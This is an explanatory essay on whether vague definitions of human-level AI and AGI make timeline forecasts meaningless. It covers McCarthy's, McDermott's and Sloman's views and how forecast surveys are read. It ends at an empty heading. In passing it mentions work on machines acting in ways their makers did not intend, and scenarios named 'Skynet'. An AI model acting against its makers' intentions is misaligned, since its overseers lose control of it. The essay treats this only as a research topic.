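# Do vague definitions of human-level AI and AGI make timeline forecasts meaningless?

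## What is being forecast, and why its definition is in question

Human-level AI is a machine whose intellectual abilities match those of humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, and most writers measure that competence against human ability. A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach such a level, given as a date or as probabilities for several dates. Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters regularly publish these forecasts, with dates ranging from a couple of years away to the next century. Some critics say it is unclear what the forecasts are predicting, because nobody has settled which abilities a machine must match or which humans it should be compared with.

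### How human ability became the yardstick

Researchers have compared machines with people since the field began. In August 1955, four of them proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The four wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The last of these goals depends on what people could do and machines could not in 1955.

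The same proposal calls a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can check whether a proposed answer is valid. This definition was meant for a theory of how efficiently machines calculate, and the proposal offers no such test for intelligence itself.

Two of them also gave definitions of the field that became standard, and both rely on a comparison with humans. John McCarthy wanted machines to behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", and Marvin Minsky wanted them to do things that "would require intelligence if done by men", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. This approach is attractive because it needs no theory of intelligence, only our ability to recognise it in one another. But it doesn't specify how many such things a machine must do, so a machine that does one meets the definition as well as a machine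 that does them all.

For decades, most AI researchers worked on one task at a time. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes how they largely settled for "narrow" AI, systems that equal or beat people at a specific task but cannot carry the skill over to another. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov but would have needed substantial reprogramming to do anything else. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but stumbled on a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Adams and colleagues wanted to return to the founders' aim, which they described as building systems with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans.

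They turned to Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, for a practical version of that goal. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he proposes measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. This standard is much more concrete than McCarthy's or Minsky's, and it allows for degrees, but someone still has to decide what fraction is enough and what counts as acceptable.

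When Adams and colleagues set out to draw a roadmap to AGI, they acknowledged that they had "neither a well-defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result". They chose as their target a system able to learn, replicate and possibly exceed human performance across the full breadth of cognitive abilities, and used the stages of child development as the path towards it. They said their list of requirements would change as understanding of AGI improved.

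### Human-level AI and AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" has two origins. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can work wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. Such machines did not have to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud thought AI would probably develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence" on the way.

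The term was then invented a second time. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel expected that title to cause a quarrel and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Another candidate, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle already used it for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them. Goertzel never thought the phrase they chose was exact. He writes that no real system is totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. He mentions a paper, co-written by Legg, that collects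 more than seventy definitions of it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, note that "human-level AI" tends to presume a human-like intelligence, while "AGI" need not. An AGI could have strengths and weaknesses that no person has, such as being excellent at proofs but poor at jokes, provided that it was competent over a wide enough range. AGI is still defined by comparison with humans, however. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe AGIs as performing at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones, and add that they draw a sharp line between narrow AI and AGI only for simplicity. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably or combine them, as Adams and colleagues did in their title.

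### How to read a timeline forecast

The simplest kind of timeline forecast gives a date or a short range of dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), compares this with his statements in April, when he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June, when he gave three to five years with an error of no more than one. He was counting from the day he spoke each time, so the ranges have to be converted to calendar dates before they can be compared. Leaving the margin of error aside, the June range ran from about the middle of 2029 to the middle of 2031, and the October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The end of the range therefore moved about twenty months earlier in the four months between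 the two statements.

A forecast date also depends on what the forecaster means by the term. Two reports of Hassabis's definition differ. 澎湃新闻 gives it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A machine could meet the second definition without meeting the first.

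Forecasters who want to express uncertainty give the probability that AGI will arrive by each of several years. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2070. These probabilities are cumulative, so the forecaster puts 40 per cent on the decade between 2030 and 2040, another 40 per cent on the three decades after that, and the last 10 per cent on everything later, including never. The 50 per cent year is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is easy to misread as the year in which the forecaster expects AGI, though the forecaster may think arrival in any particular year, including that one, is improbable.

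Such a forecast is hard to refute with a single outcome. Arrival in either 2032 or 2065 would fit the example above. The usual check is to look at many forecasts together and see whether about one in ten of the events given a 10 per cent chance happened. That check requires being able to tell whether each event happened.

Surveys must also combine many people's answers into one, usually by taking the median, which is the middle answer when they are ordered from earliest to latest. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2090 and "never", the median is 2045. It would still be 2045 if the fourth person had answered 2050, so the median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Unlike an ordinary average, it can be calculated when some people answer "never".

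In the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers, as given in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so no single respondent may have given all three. The medians also depend on who answered. According to the 2017 paper, only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI, meaning that they were among the hundred most cited authors in the field.

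The "median expert" in many reports is the middle answer to one question, not a person. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* has the median expert predicting that top AI companies will be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030. Sometimes the published figure is a median of medians. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 for HLMI, which there means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Each forecaster supplies the year by which they think HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived, and the published figure is the median of those years.

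Other surveys average whole probability curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and took the mean of the curves. The result can differ from the median. If nine of ten forecasters see no chance of AGI by 2030 and the tenth is certain of it, the averaged curve gives a 10 per cent chance by 2030, but the median forecast is zero. An averaged forecast may therefore reach 10 per cent early because a few people are confident that AGI will come soon, or because everyone gives it a small chance.

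The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI, defined in this survey as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. The fixed-probability group put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-period group put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Both groups read the same definition, so a change in the definition did not cause this twofold difference.

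### Four questions, and the objection

Arguments about timelines often run together four questions that can have quite different answers.

The Dartmouth conjecture was that such AI is possible, and it included no date. Someone who agrees with it can still think that such AI is centuries away, or that nobody will ever choose to build it.

A timeline forecast estimates when human-level AI will arrive, but surveys sometimes also collect views on whether it will arrive at all. The 2017 paper describes a poll that asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would arrive. A quarter of respondents chose "never", which does not show whether they thought it impossible or merely expected that it would not happen.

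*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Weeks later, Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. There are two reasons people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. There may be a fact that nobody can detect, as when an illness begins years before any symptom. Or the word may be too loose for there to be a fact, as when two people looking at the same photograph dispute whether a man is bald. Better tests would help with the first problem, but only a decision about what the word means would help with the second.

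Grace and colleagues justify their survey on the grounds that companies, universities and governments already working on the opportunities and threats of AI need some judgement of how it will unfold. These groups need to know different things. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss both machines that outcompete people for jobs and machines that act in ways their makers did not intend, and a ministry preparing for the first may care about a different year from a laboratory preparing for the second. Some choices do not depend on the date, because the same step would be worth taking whether the machine came in 2030 or in 2050.

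The objection examined here starts from the third question and leads to a conclusion about the second. The objection is that "human-level AI" and "AGI" have no definite meaning, so nothing that happens in a given year could settle whether such AI arrived that year. A forecast that names a date for its arrival would therefore be neither right nor wrong.

Drew McDermott and Aaron Sloman supplied the best-known premises for the argument that vague definitions make timeline forecasts meaningless. McDermott, an American computer scientist, denied in 2007 that human-level intelligence is a well-defined goal. Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, made related objections around the same time. Whether either of them concluded that forecasts are meaningless still needs to be checked against their writings.

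## McDermott's 2007 objection: human-level intelligence is not a well-defined goal

McDermott made his objection in a four-page paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, printed directly after papers by Goertzel and McCarthy. A year earlier, he had criticised the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions in the same journal. That criticism was mostly about whether Kurzweil had good reasons for his predictions, and had little to do with the meaning of "human-level".

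### The dispute over Kurzweil's predictions

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would lead to a "singularity", a period in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and transforms society. He dated it to 2045. McDermott responded with *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006).

Proulx's (2007) summary of the exchange lists three of McDermott's criticisms: Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was coming, we would still not understand human intelligence after scanning a human brain into a computer, and it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their own capacities without limit.

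None of these criticisms depends on what "human-level" means. A working copy of someone's brain would presumably have that person's abilities, so comparing it with humans would be unusually easy, even if nobody understood how the copy worked. The point about unlimited growth concerns what machines might do after matching humans.

Goertzel replied to Kurzweil and McDermott in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He took the singularity seriously as a hypothesis but thought Kurzweil was too sure of it. According to Proulx, Goertzel wanted Kurzweil's probabilities and dates to come with confidence intervals, because people tend to be overconfident. He also recommended scenario analysis, in which researchers, business leaders and others describe several specific futures in detail instead of predicting only one. His own scenarios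 included steady incremental progress, research that reaches a dead end, and several kinds of singularity, among them two he called "Skynet" and "AI Big Brother".

Goertzel also proposed a route to AGI that does not require brain scanning: putting learning programs into virtual worlds such as *Second Life*, perhaps as talking parrots. Each parrot would have its own knowledge and habits, and a built-in goal of using language correctly. It would learn from conversations with thousands of human players. Later versions might look like people and explore the virtual world in pursuit of their own goals. Goertzel thought this could succeed before anyone emulated a whole brain. The proposal avoids McDermott's criticism of brain scanning, but it was only a plan, and it depended on the parrots learning to talk.

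About twenty pages before McDermott's paper begins, Goertzel had already conceded that it is hard to say what the human level would be. This was one reason he preferred "AGI" to "human-level AI"; another was that human minds may not be the smartest possible. Yet he also thought that people then alive might see AGI, so he didn't regard a loose definition as a reason to stop forecasting. His confidence intervals would not have made the definition more precise, because they describe uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, and two people can accept the same interval while disagreeing about what would count as AGI.

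### McCarthy's forecast without a date

McCarthy, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal half a century earlier, wrote the next paper in the volume, *From here to human-level AI* (McCarthy, 2007). In the abstract, he predicted that researchers would achieve human-level AI but would almost certainly need new ideas first, so nobody could reliably predict the date, which might be five years away or five hundred.

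McCarthy had been giving this estimate for years. He had used the same two numbers against Kurzweil in *The Singularity* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), a page of replies from the Edge Foundation. There he objected to Kurzweil's "putting a date on it" when the field still lacked fundamental concepts. He also denied that progress was accelerating. Crossing North America to the Pacific took an expedition at the start of the nineteenth century, and by 1869 there was a railway. McCarthy thought twentieth-century inventions, including the computer and the internet, had changed people's lives less.

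His argument depends on what kind of work remains. In an introduction to AI for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) described a minority who thought human-level intelligence would come from writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast databases of facts. If they were right, one could estimate when the work would be finished from how much was left and how fast people were doing it. McCarthy sided with the majority, who thought the field still lacked basic ideas, and nobody can schedule when those will come. He also did not think faster hardware would help, since in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them.

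In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether "more of the same" would be enough, such as computers a thousand times faster, more entries in the common-sense database Cyc, or bigger neural nets, and he answered no. Neural networks have since grown enormously and can hold conversations and write programs, so he probably underestimated what scale could do, though new ideas also contributed to that progress.

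McCarthy did make a forecast, however, adding in the 2007 abstract that he would be "inclined to bet on this 21st century". Someone who accepts that bet at even odds puts the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2100 at 50 per cent or more. His range of five to five hundred years, counted from 2007, runs from 2012 to 2507. He rejected the idea of a reliable date, and his bet is compatible with a great deal of doubt about the decade.

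He could bet on human-level AI because he had some idea of what it would involve. An earlier version of McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* explains this with an exam question asking students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects them to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Anyone marking these answers needs to know about falling objects, shadows and janitors, and nobody could write down every relevant fact in advance.

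McCarthy called this the "common sense informatic situation" and thought coping with it was the key to human-level AI. He contrasted it with a "bounded" situation, in which a person has decided beforehand what to take into account. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newton's theory of gravity has decided to ignore the gas escaping from the comet. McCarthy thought almost all AI experiments up to then had dealt with bounded situations. He complained in 2007 that slow progress and the demand for useful products had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes leaving humans to do part of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

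This describes an ability the machine must have but not how well it must perform to qualify. McCarthy didn't specify that in his introduction for lay readers either, and McDermott could have agreed with what he wrote there about AI's aim and about intelligence. McCarthy wrote that AI's ultimate aim was programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. He also wrote that there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to humans, that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" was not a yes-or-no question, and that cognitive scientists had not worked out exactly what the human abilities are.

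McCarthy was comfortable without a definition, and his remarks on what he called approximate concepts suggest why. He wrote in the earlier version of the paper that there is no truth about whether certain rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is still true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953 and that McCarthy himself never set foot on it. In his 2004 slides, he added the question of whether the climbers Mallory and Irvine reached the top in 1924. That question has an answer, which we may not know, even though the mountain has no exact edge. He concluded that trying to define such concepts precisely is a waste of time and that different attempts will give different results.

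His other example was the welfare of a chicken. Feeding the chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, but McCarthy thought there was no truth about whether it would be better off living in comfort until slaughter or escaping and risking starvation and foxes. Approximate concepts therefore give definite answers to some questions and none to others. McCarthy was describing what an intelligent program must be able to reason about, and he did not apply either example to the term "human-level AI". His bet has a definite outcome if asking whether human-level AI has arrived is like asking whether someone has reached the summit of Everest, but it may have none if the question is more like asking which life is better for the chicken.

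### What McDermott claimed

The third paper, *Level-headed* (McDermott, 2007), comes immediately after McCarthy's. The computer science bibliography dblp lists McDermott as its only author. Another index also credits Eugene Charniak (Charniak and McDermott, 2007). That is probably a mistake, because the abstract in that index uses the first person singular ("I don't believe", "I am optimistic").

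In the first sentence of his abstract, McDermott says that he does not believe human-level intelligence is a well-defined goal. He doesn't say what would make a goal well-defined. Human-level intelligence clearly doesn't meet the Dartmouth proposal's standard of a mechanical test, but neither do many goals that people pursue and sometimes reach.

His reason is that, as researchers learn more about thinking and computation, "the mileposts will keep changing in ways that we can't predict". Chess illustrates this, although the example is McCarthy's and does not appear in McDermott's abstract. AI researchers had treated chess as a model problem, as geneticists do fruit flies. By 2007 programs played at grandmaster level, but McCarthy thought they did so by substituting huge amounts of calculation for understanding. Once researchers had learned that this was possible, a win at chess was weaker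 evidence of progress towards human-level intelligence than it had seemed.

McDermott also made the separate claim that he expected people's esteem for past achievements to change just as unpredictably. If someone had forecast that a machine would beat the world chess champion by 2000, Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 would have made the forecast correct, and no later change of opinion about chess could make it wrong. Esteem matters more to a forecast of "human-level" AI, because people applying that term may be judging how impressive an achievement is as well as whether it happened.

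McDermott writes that it would be "fun" to have a computer that solved brain teasers as well as the average scientist, but he calls a focus on such things parochial. Scientists enjoy puzzles and are good at them, so they may overrate puzzles as a sign of intelligence. McCarthy describes a related problem with IQ tests. Children who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to do well at other mental tasks, so this ability is useful to measure in a child. But even a very limited computer can repeat digits, and that tells us almost nothing about what else it can do. A test that works for people may depend on abilities that occur together in people but not in machines.

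McDermott's main complaint about brain teasers is that they leave out language. He thought that language plays a crucial role in everything humans do and that researchers understood this role "hardly at all on a computational level". He was optimistic that they would eventually work it out, but thought they would need new ideas. He ends the abstract by asking whether people and machines will understand each other once they can talk. If they don't, people might find it hard to judge how a machine's intelligence compares with ours even after it has mastered language.

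McDermott was optimistic about language. He expected researchers to solve what he regarded as the central problem, but he doubted whether "human-level intelligence" would be a good description of what they had achieved. His optimism is important because his paper is easily mistaken for an argument that AI must fail.

The weakest part of McDermott's argument is the step from changing mileposts to an ill-defined goal. If the mileposts turn out to be in the wrong places, the goal may still be the same, and people may only have misjudged how far away it is. McDermott needs a further premise, that we have no idea of human-level intelligence apart from the achievements we currently take as signs of it. That premise is plausible, since the founders of AI defined their aim by pointing to things people do, and McCarthy admitted that nobody had a complete account of what those things are. But people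 also compare one another's abilities all the time without a theory of intelligence, so they may have more to go on than a list of achievements.

### Whether McDermott objected to forecasts

In *Level-headed*, McDermott criticizes human-level intelligence as a poor "goal" for researchers, and one of the paper's three keywords is "methodology". The abstract gives no dates or probabilities and does not mention timeline forecasts, though it does call the mileposts and people's esteem for past work unpredictable.

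A later philosophical essay, *Where lies the grail?*, makes a similar criticism but explicitly sets aside the question of timing. It argues that unless human-level intelligence is reasonably well defined, it cannot serve as the ultimate goal of AI research or as a standard for assessing machines. One can accept this and still think that forecasts are possible, because a forecast only needs an outcome that people can recognise afterwards, not a goal that helps them choose what research to do next.

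McDermott's claim about mileposts creates two problems for forecasters that he did not spell out. One is that they may misjudge how far away human-level AI is. Someone who believed in 1990 that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be close to human level had reason, after 1997, to expect human-level AI soon. That forecast could be badly wrong without being meaningless.

The other problem arises when people later judge a forecast by a different standard from the one the forecaster had in mind. Suppose someone in 2007 predicted human-level AI by 2040, thinking mainly of machines that could hold a conversation and do office work. By 2040, people may have seen such machines for years and reserve the term for something harder. They could then judge the forecast wrong even though it came true in the sense the forecaster meant.

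Forecasters can avoid this by writing down the standard when they make the forecast. For McDermott's own example of brain teasers, one could give a set of puzzles to a hundred scientists and a computer, and check whether the computer scored at least as well as the scientists' average. A forecast about that test would have a clear outcome. But McDermott would presumably reply that the test is parochial, and that a forecaster who predicted its result correctly had not said much about human-level intelligence. Exact forecasts are therefore possible despite his objection, but they may not be about the thing people wanted to know.

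### A missing idea and a missing target

McCarthy and McDermott give different reasons to distrust a confident date for human-level AI, and a medical comparison helps show the difference.

Suppose a health ministry asks when doctors will be able to cure a particular infection, and defines a cure as a treatment that leaves at least 95 per cent of patients with no trace of the bacterium a year later. Researchers might have no idea how to achieve this. They might say, as McCarthy did about AI, that it could take five years or five hundred. Yet a clinical trial would show whether a new treatment met the standard, so a forecast that gave a 10 per cent chance of a cure by 2030 would be about a definite event. A discovery about how the bacterium survives existing drugs might also give researchers good reason to narrow their estimate.

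Now suppose the ministry asks when medicine will give people perfect health. One doctor might take this to mean the absence of disease, another might also require good eyesight and physical fitness, and a third might think that nobody who is ageing is in perfect health. All three could agree on every test result for a patient and still disagree about whether the patient qualified. More research would not settle this, and it could add to the disagreement by giving doctors new things to measure. A wider range of dates, such as "five to five hundred years", would not help either, because people would still not know what was being forecast.

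McCarthy treated human-level AI as more like a cure for a disease, which is a clear goal even if nobody knows when it will be reached. He was uncertain about the date because it depended on ideas nobody had yet had, and he expected a new idea to change the estimate. McDermott's claim that the goal is not well defined makes human-level AI more like perfect health. But he agreed with McCarthy that new ideas were needed, at least for language. On his view, forecasters don't know how long it will take to work out language, and once researchers have done so, people may still disagree about whether the result is human-level intelligence.

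The two problems call for different remedies. A forecaster who doesn't know when a necessary idea will be discovered can spread the probability over many years, as McCarthy's range does. If the target is undefined, the forecaster has to choose one and can then be asked to justify the choice. When a single wide range covers both problems, readers can't tell whether an expert who gives 2030 and another who gives 2090 disagree about the pace of discovery or are forecasting different machines.

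Research can also make a target clearer, which McDermott does not consider in his abstract. Doctors once diagnosed consumption from symptoms such as coughing and weight loss, which other illnesses also cause. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes the disease, now called tuberculosis, and this gave doctors a new and more exact way to tell who had it and who had recovered. Research on intelligence might do the same for "human-level AI" if a few underlying mechanisms turn out to account for most of what people can do. Researchers might instead find more and more abilities that vary independently, and then McDermott's mileposts would keep moving.

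## Sloman's objections: there is no single human level to reach

McDermott expected the signs of human-level intelligence to change as researchers learned more. Sloman's objection would hold even if they learned nothing more. He thought minds differ in so many ways that they can't all be placed on one scale. If he was right, there is no single "human level" for a machine to reach.

### The texts of 2006 and 2008

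Sloman made his plainest criticism of the term in *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006), which said many AI researchers were interested in "an ill-defined future goal which is roughly characterised as 'human-level' AI". In the next sentence, Sloman and his colleagues nevertheless said they would discuss the requirements for achieving it.

Two papers from 2008 develop the reasoning. One, *The well-designed young mathematician* (Sloman, 2008), appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* a year after the journal printed McDermott's "Level-headed". In the abstract, Sloman offered to put an essay by McCarthy on child development into a broader context, "a space of sets of requirements and a space of designs".

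The other, a workshop paper on how minds monitor and control their own thinking, comes closer to an objection. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) wrote that assessing a design "need not be production of a measurement", such as "a number or a total 'fitness' ordering", which would rank any design against any other. He preferred "structured descriptions of strengths and weaknesses in various conditions", like those in the more useful consumer reports. The paper does not use the phrase "human-level AI", so the complaint about the term comes from 2006, and the 2008 paper gives a reason for it.

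### A space with many dimensions

Sloman had been arguing this since 1984, when he published "The structure of the space of possible minds". Ball (2022) quotes that paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote. Adults differ from one another, from children and from infants. People differ between cultures, humans differ from chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and all of these differ from machines. Even two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. He proposed describing each mind by what it can and can't do, including internal acts such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem.

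Sloman expected research on minds to reveal many boundaries and "not two but many extremes". He rejected both the single boundary that people assume when they ask whether a dog or a computer has a mind and the smooth scale they usually assume when they talk about degrees of intelligence: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy".

His later work gives examples of such boundaries. *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (Sloman, 2010) describes simple animals in which a threat triggers both fighting and fleeing, and the stronger response wins. Insects probably work this way. A person deciding whether to move house can imagine several futures, compare them and remember the comparison for later. An insect that works this way has no mechanism for doing that, and a faster nervous system would not supply one. Sloman also thought there were many intermediate designs, so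 he did not treat planning as a single boundary between things with minds and things without.

To compare minds, Sloman distinguished two spaces. Requirements space, which he also called niche space, contains the different sets of demands a mind may have to meet. Design space contains the different ways of building a mind that could meet them. A design is good or bad only in relation to some set of requirements.

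Sloman and colleagues point out that a deer can walk within hours of birth, or even minutes, and can soon run with the herd to escape predators. A human baby is almost helpless, but it may grow up to solve problems that none of its ancestors faced. Neither design is better overall, since the deer's is better for surviving its first day among predators and the human's is better for adapting to unfamiliar surroundings over a lifetime. Sloman (1998), in *What Sort of Architecture is Required for a Human-Like Agent?*, concluded more generally that "there is no one optimal design, as biological diversity on earth shows".

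Humans meet different demands at different ages and in different occupations, so a machine could match some humans and not others. The word "level" obscures the need to choose which demands count, because it suggests a single measure, like the height of water in a tank. According to an article on the robotics site Robohub, people who predict machines as smart as humans probably don't mean newborn babies or two-year-olds. They probably mean adults, but they rarely say so.

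It is also unclear which human characteristics count. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues argue that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and that people often confuse it with broader aspects of human psychology. One researcher might therefore require ambition or affection, while another might require only problem-solving ability.

### Four minds and five abilities

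The table below illustrates the objection with rough judgements about a four-year-old child, an adult mathematician, a crow and a present-day language model without a robot body. The crow's entry for bending wire is based on Betty, a New Caledonian crow that made hooks out of wire in a laboratory at Oxford. Sloman and his colleagues called this a spectacular example of an animal using what it knows in a new way.

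| Ability | Four-year-old | Mathematician | Crow | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a nest in a treetop | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bend a wire into a hook to reach food | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explain why a ladder with loose rungs is unsafe | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prove a new theorem | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer questions in thirty languages | No | No | No | Yes |

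One mind clearly ranks above another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. Of the six pairs that the four minds form, only one passes this test, with the mathematician ranking above the child. In every other pair, each mind is better than the other at something. The crow beats the mathematician at building nests but loses at proving theorems. The language model beats the child at three of the five abilities but can't bend a wire. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves the rest unranked.

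Adding up points would produce a complete ranking, but the ranking would depend on the questions chosen. If "yes" earns one point and "sometimes" earns half a point, the mathematician and the language model tie with three points, the crow has two and the child has one. Replacing the question about languages with one about dressing a doll, a task Sloman suggested for testing a child-like robot, changes the order. The mathematician then leads with four points, and the language model falls from joint first to joint last, tied with the child and the crow on two.

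If the same minds tended to do well at everything, almost any sensible list would rank them in about the same order by total score. This is roughly true of people for many mental abilities, so it is fairly natural to describe them as having higher or lower ability. These four minds clearly don't fit that pattern, and a machine built very differently from a person may have equally uneven abilities.

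### Scenarios as measures of progress

Sloman had to explain how to measure progress without a single scale. In November 2002, Tony Tether, the director of the American military research agency DARPA, asked for metrics at a meeting about intelligent systems. Sloman's answer grew into a set of online notes, *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, last updated in November 2007. He argued there that a target can be precise without being a number. He was willing to convert achievements into a score, but he warned that the score would mislead, like "any one-dimensional projection of a complex evaluation".

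Sloman proposed writing scenarios, similar to short film scripts, in which a robot does something that a child between two and five can do. In his main example, a child fetches a box from a high shelf. In the simplest version, a ladder is already in place, and the child climbs it, takes the box and climbs down. In the next, the box is too far to one side, so the child has to climb down and move the ladder. In later versions, the ladder is at the other end of the room, or the child has to build one from rungs, rails and a mallet. If the rungs are loose, the child refuses to climb, explains why, and suggests nails or glue.

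Many scenarios come with a second scenario in which the robot must show that it understands what it is doing. If someone asks why it is climbing the ladder, it should say something like "To get the box". "To increase my height above the floor" would also be true but would be the wrong answer, and Sloman asks what a robot would need in order to understand that.

Sloman thought a real project would need several hundred scenarios, or even thousands. The ladder examples don't involve sand, water, mud, time pressure, conflicting wishes or people whose moods the robot has to notice. He also required the robot to handle many scenarios without its designers preparing it for each one.

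This approach was partly a response to McCarthy, who had listed seven obstacles to human-level AI. Sloman and colleagues thought there were far more. Most of McCarthy's problems were about thinking, reasoning and answering questions, but children learn to see, handle and play with things before they can talk. Most people can look at a photograph of a cup and saucer and tell where a finger and thumb could grip the cup, and how the grip must turn as it moves around the rim. In 2006, Sloman and colleagues knew of no computer vision system that could do this.

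They recommended starting with scenarios far beyond the robots of the time and working backwards to easier ones, until researchers reached something they could almost do. They contrasted this "backward chaining" with the usual habit of asking how to improve an existing system, often on a fixed benchmark. Such improvements might be useful without bringing anyone closer to the long-term goal. They wanted many research groups to contribute tasks that everyone agreed were hard and worth doing, even if the groups disagreed about how to build the robot.

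The scenarios would be ordered by difficulty and dependency. Moving the ladder and then fetching the box requires the ability to climb. But explaining why loose rungs are dangerous doesn't require the ability to build a ladder, so neither has to come first. Sloman noted that a total ordering would be much harder to justify than a partial one.

Researchers could put dates on such scenarios, and Sloman did something similar. He imagined 200 of them, with points for completing various groups, and sketched a timetable of 10 points after one year, 40 after three, 60 after five and 200 after ten. He meant these numbers to show how a project could set targets, not to predict that anyone would meet them. But the timetable only makes sense if people can tell which scenarios a robot has completed by a given year. A forecaster could use the same scenarios to estimate, for example, the chance that by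 the end of 2035 a robot will build a ladder from parts and refuse to climb it if the rungs are loose.

Sloman also said he was not claiming that anyone could build a convincing replica of a human child within the next few decades. He would have had little reason to say this if he thought it was meaningless to ask when this might happen. His objection therefore applies to forecasts that use "human level" as a single target, but not to forecasts of particular abilities.

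But his scenarios would need more detail before they could settle a forecast. Several require a "sensible" answer, and Sloman does not say which answers qualify, so a forecaster would have to appoint judges or write a marking scheme. A single performance would also not show whether the designers had trained the robot for that particular ladder. Testers could address this by using ladders and rooms that neither the robot nor its designers had seen.

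The order of the scenarios is also a doubtful guide to which machines will achieve first. Sloman and colleagues suggested that the ability to perceive and handle objects evolved before language and may be a prerequisite for it, and they thought robots would need something similar. Yet language models, which learned mainly from text, can explain why loose rungs are dangerous without having climbed a ladder. Machines may therefore acquire abilities in a different order from children. A forecaster could still date each scenario separately, but assuming that the "earlier" ones must come first would be risky.

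### The exchange with McDermott

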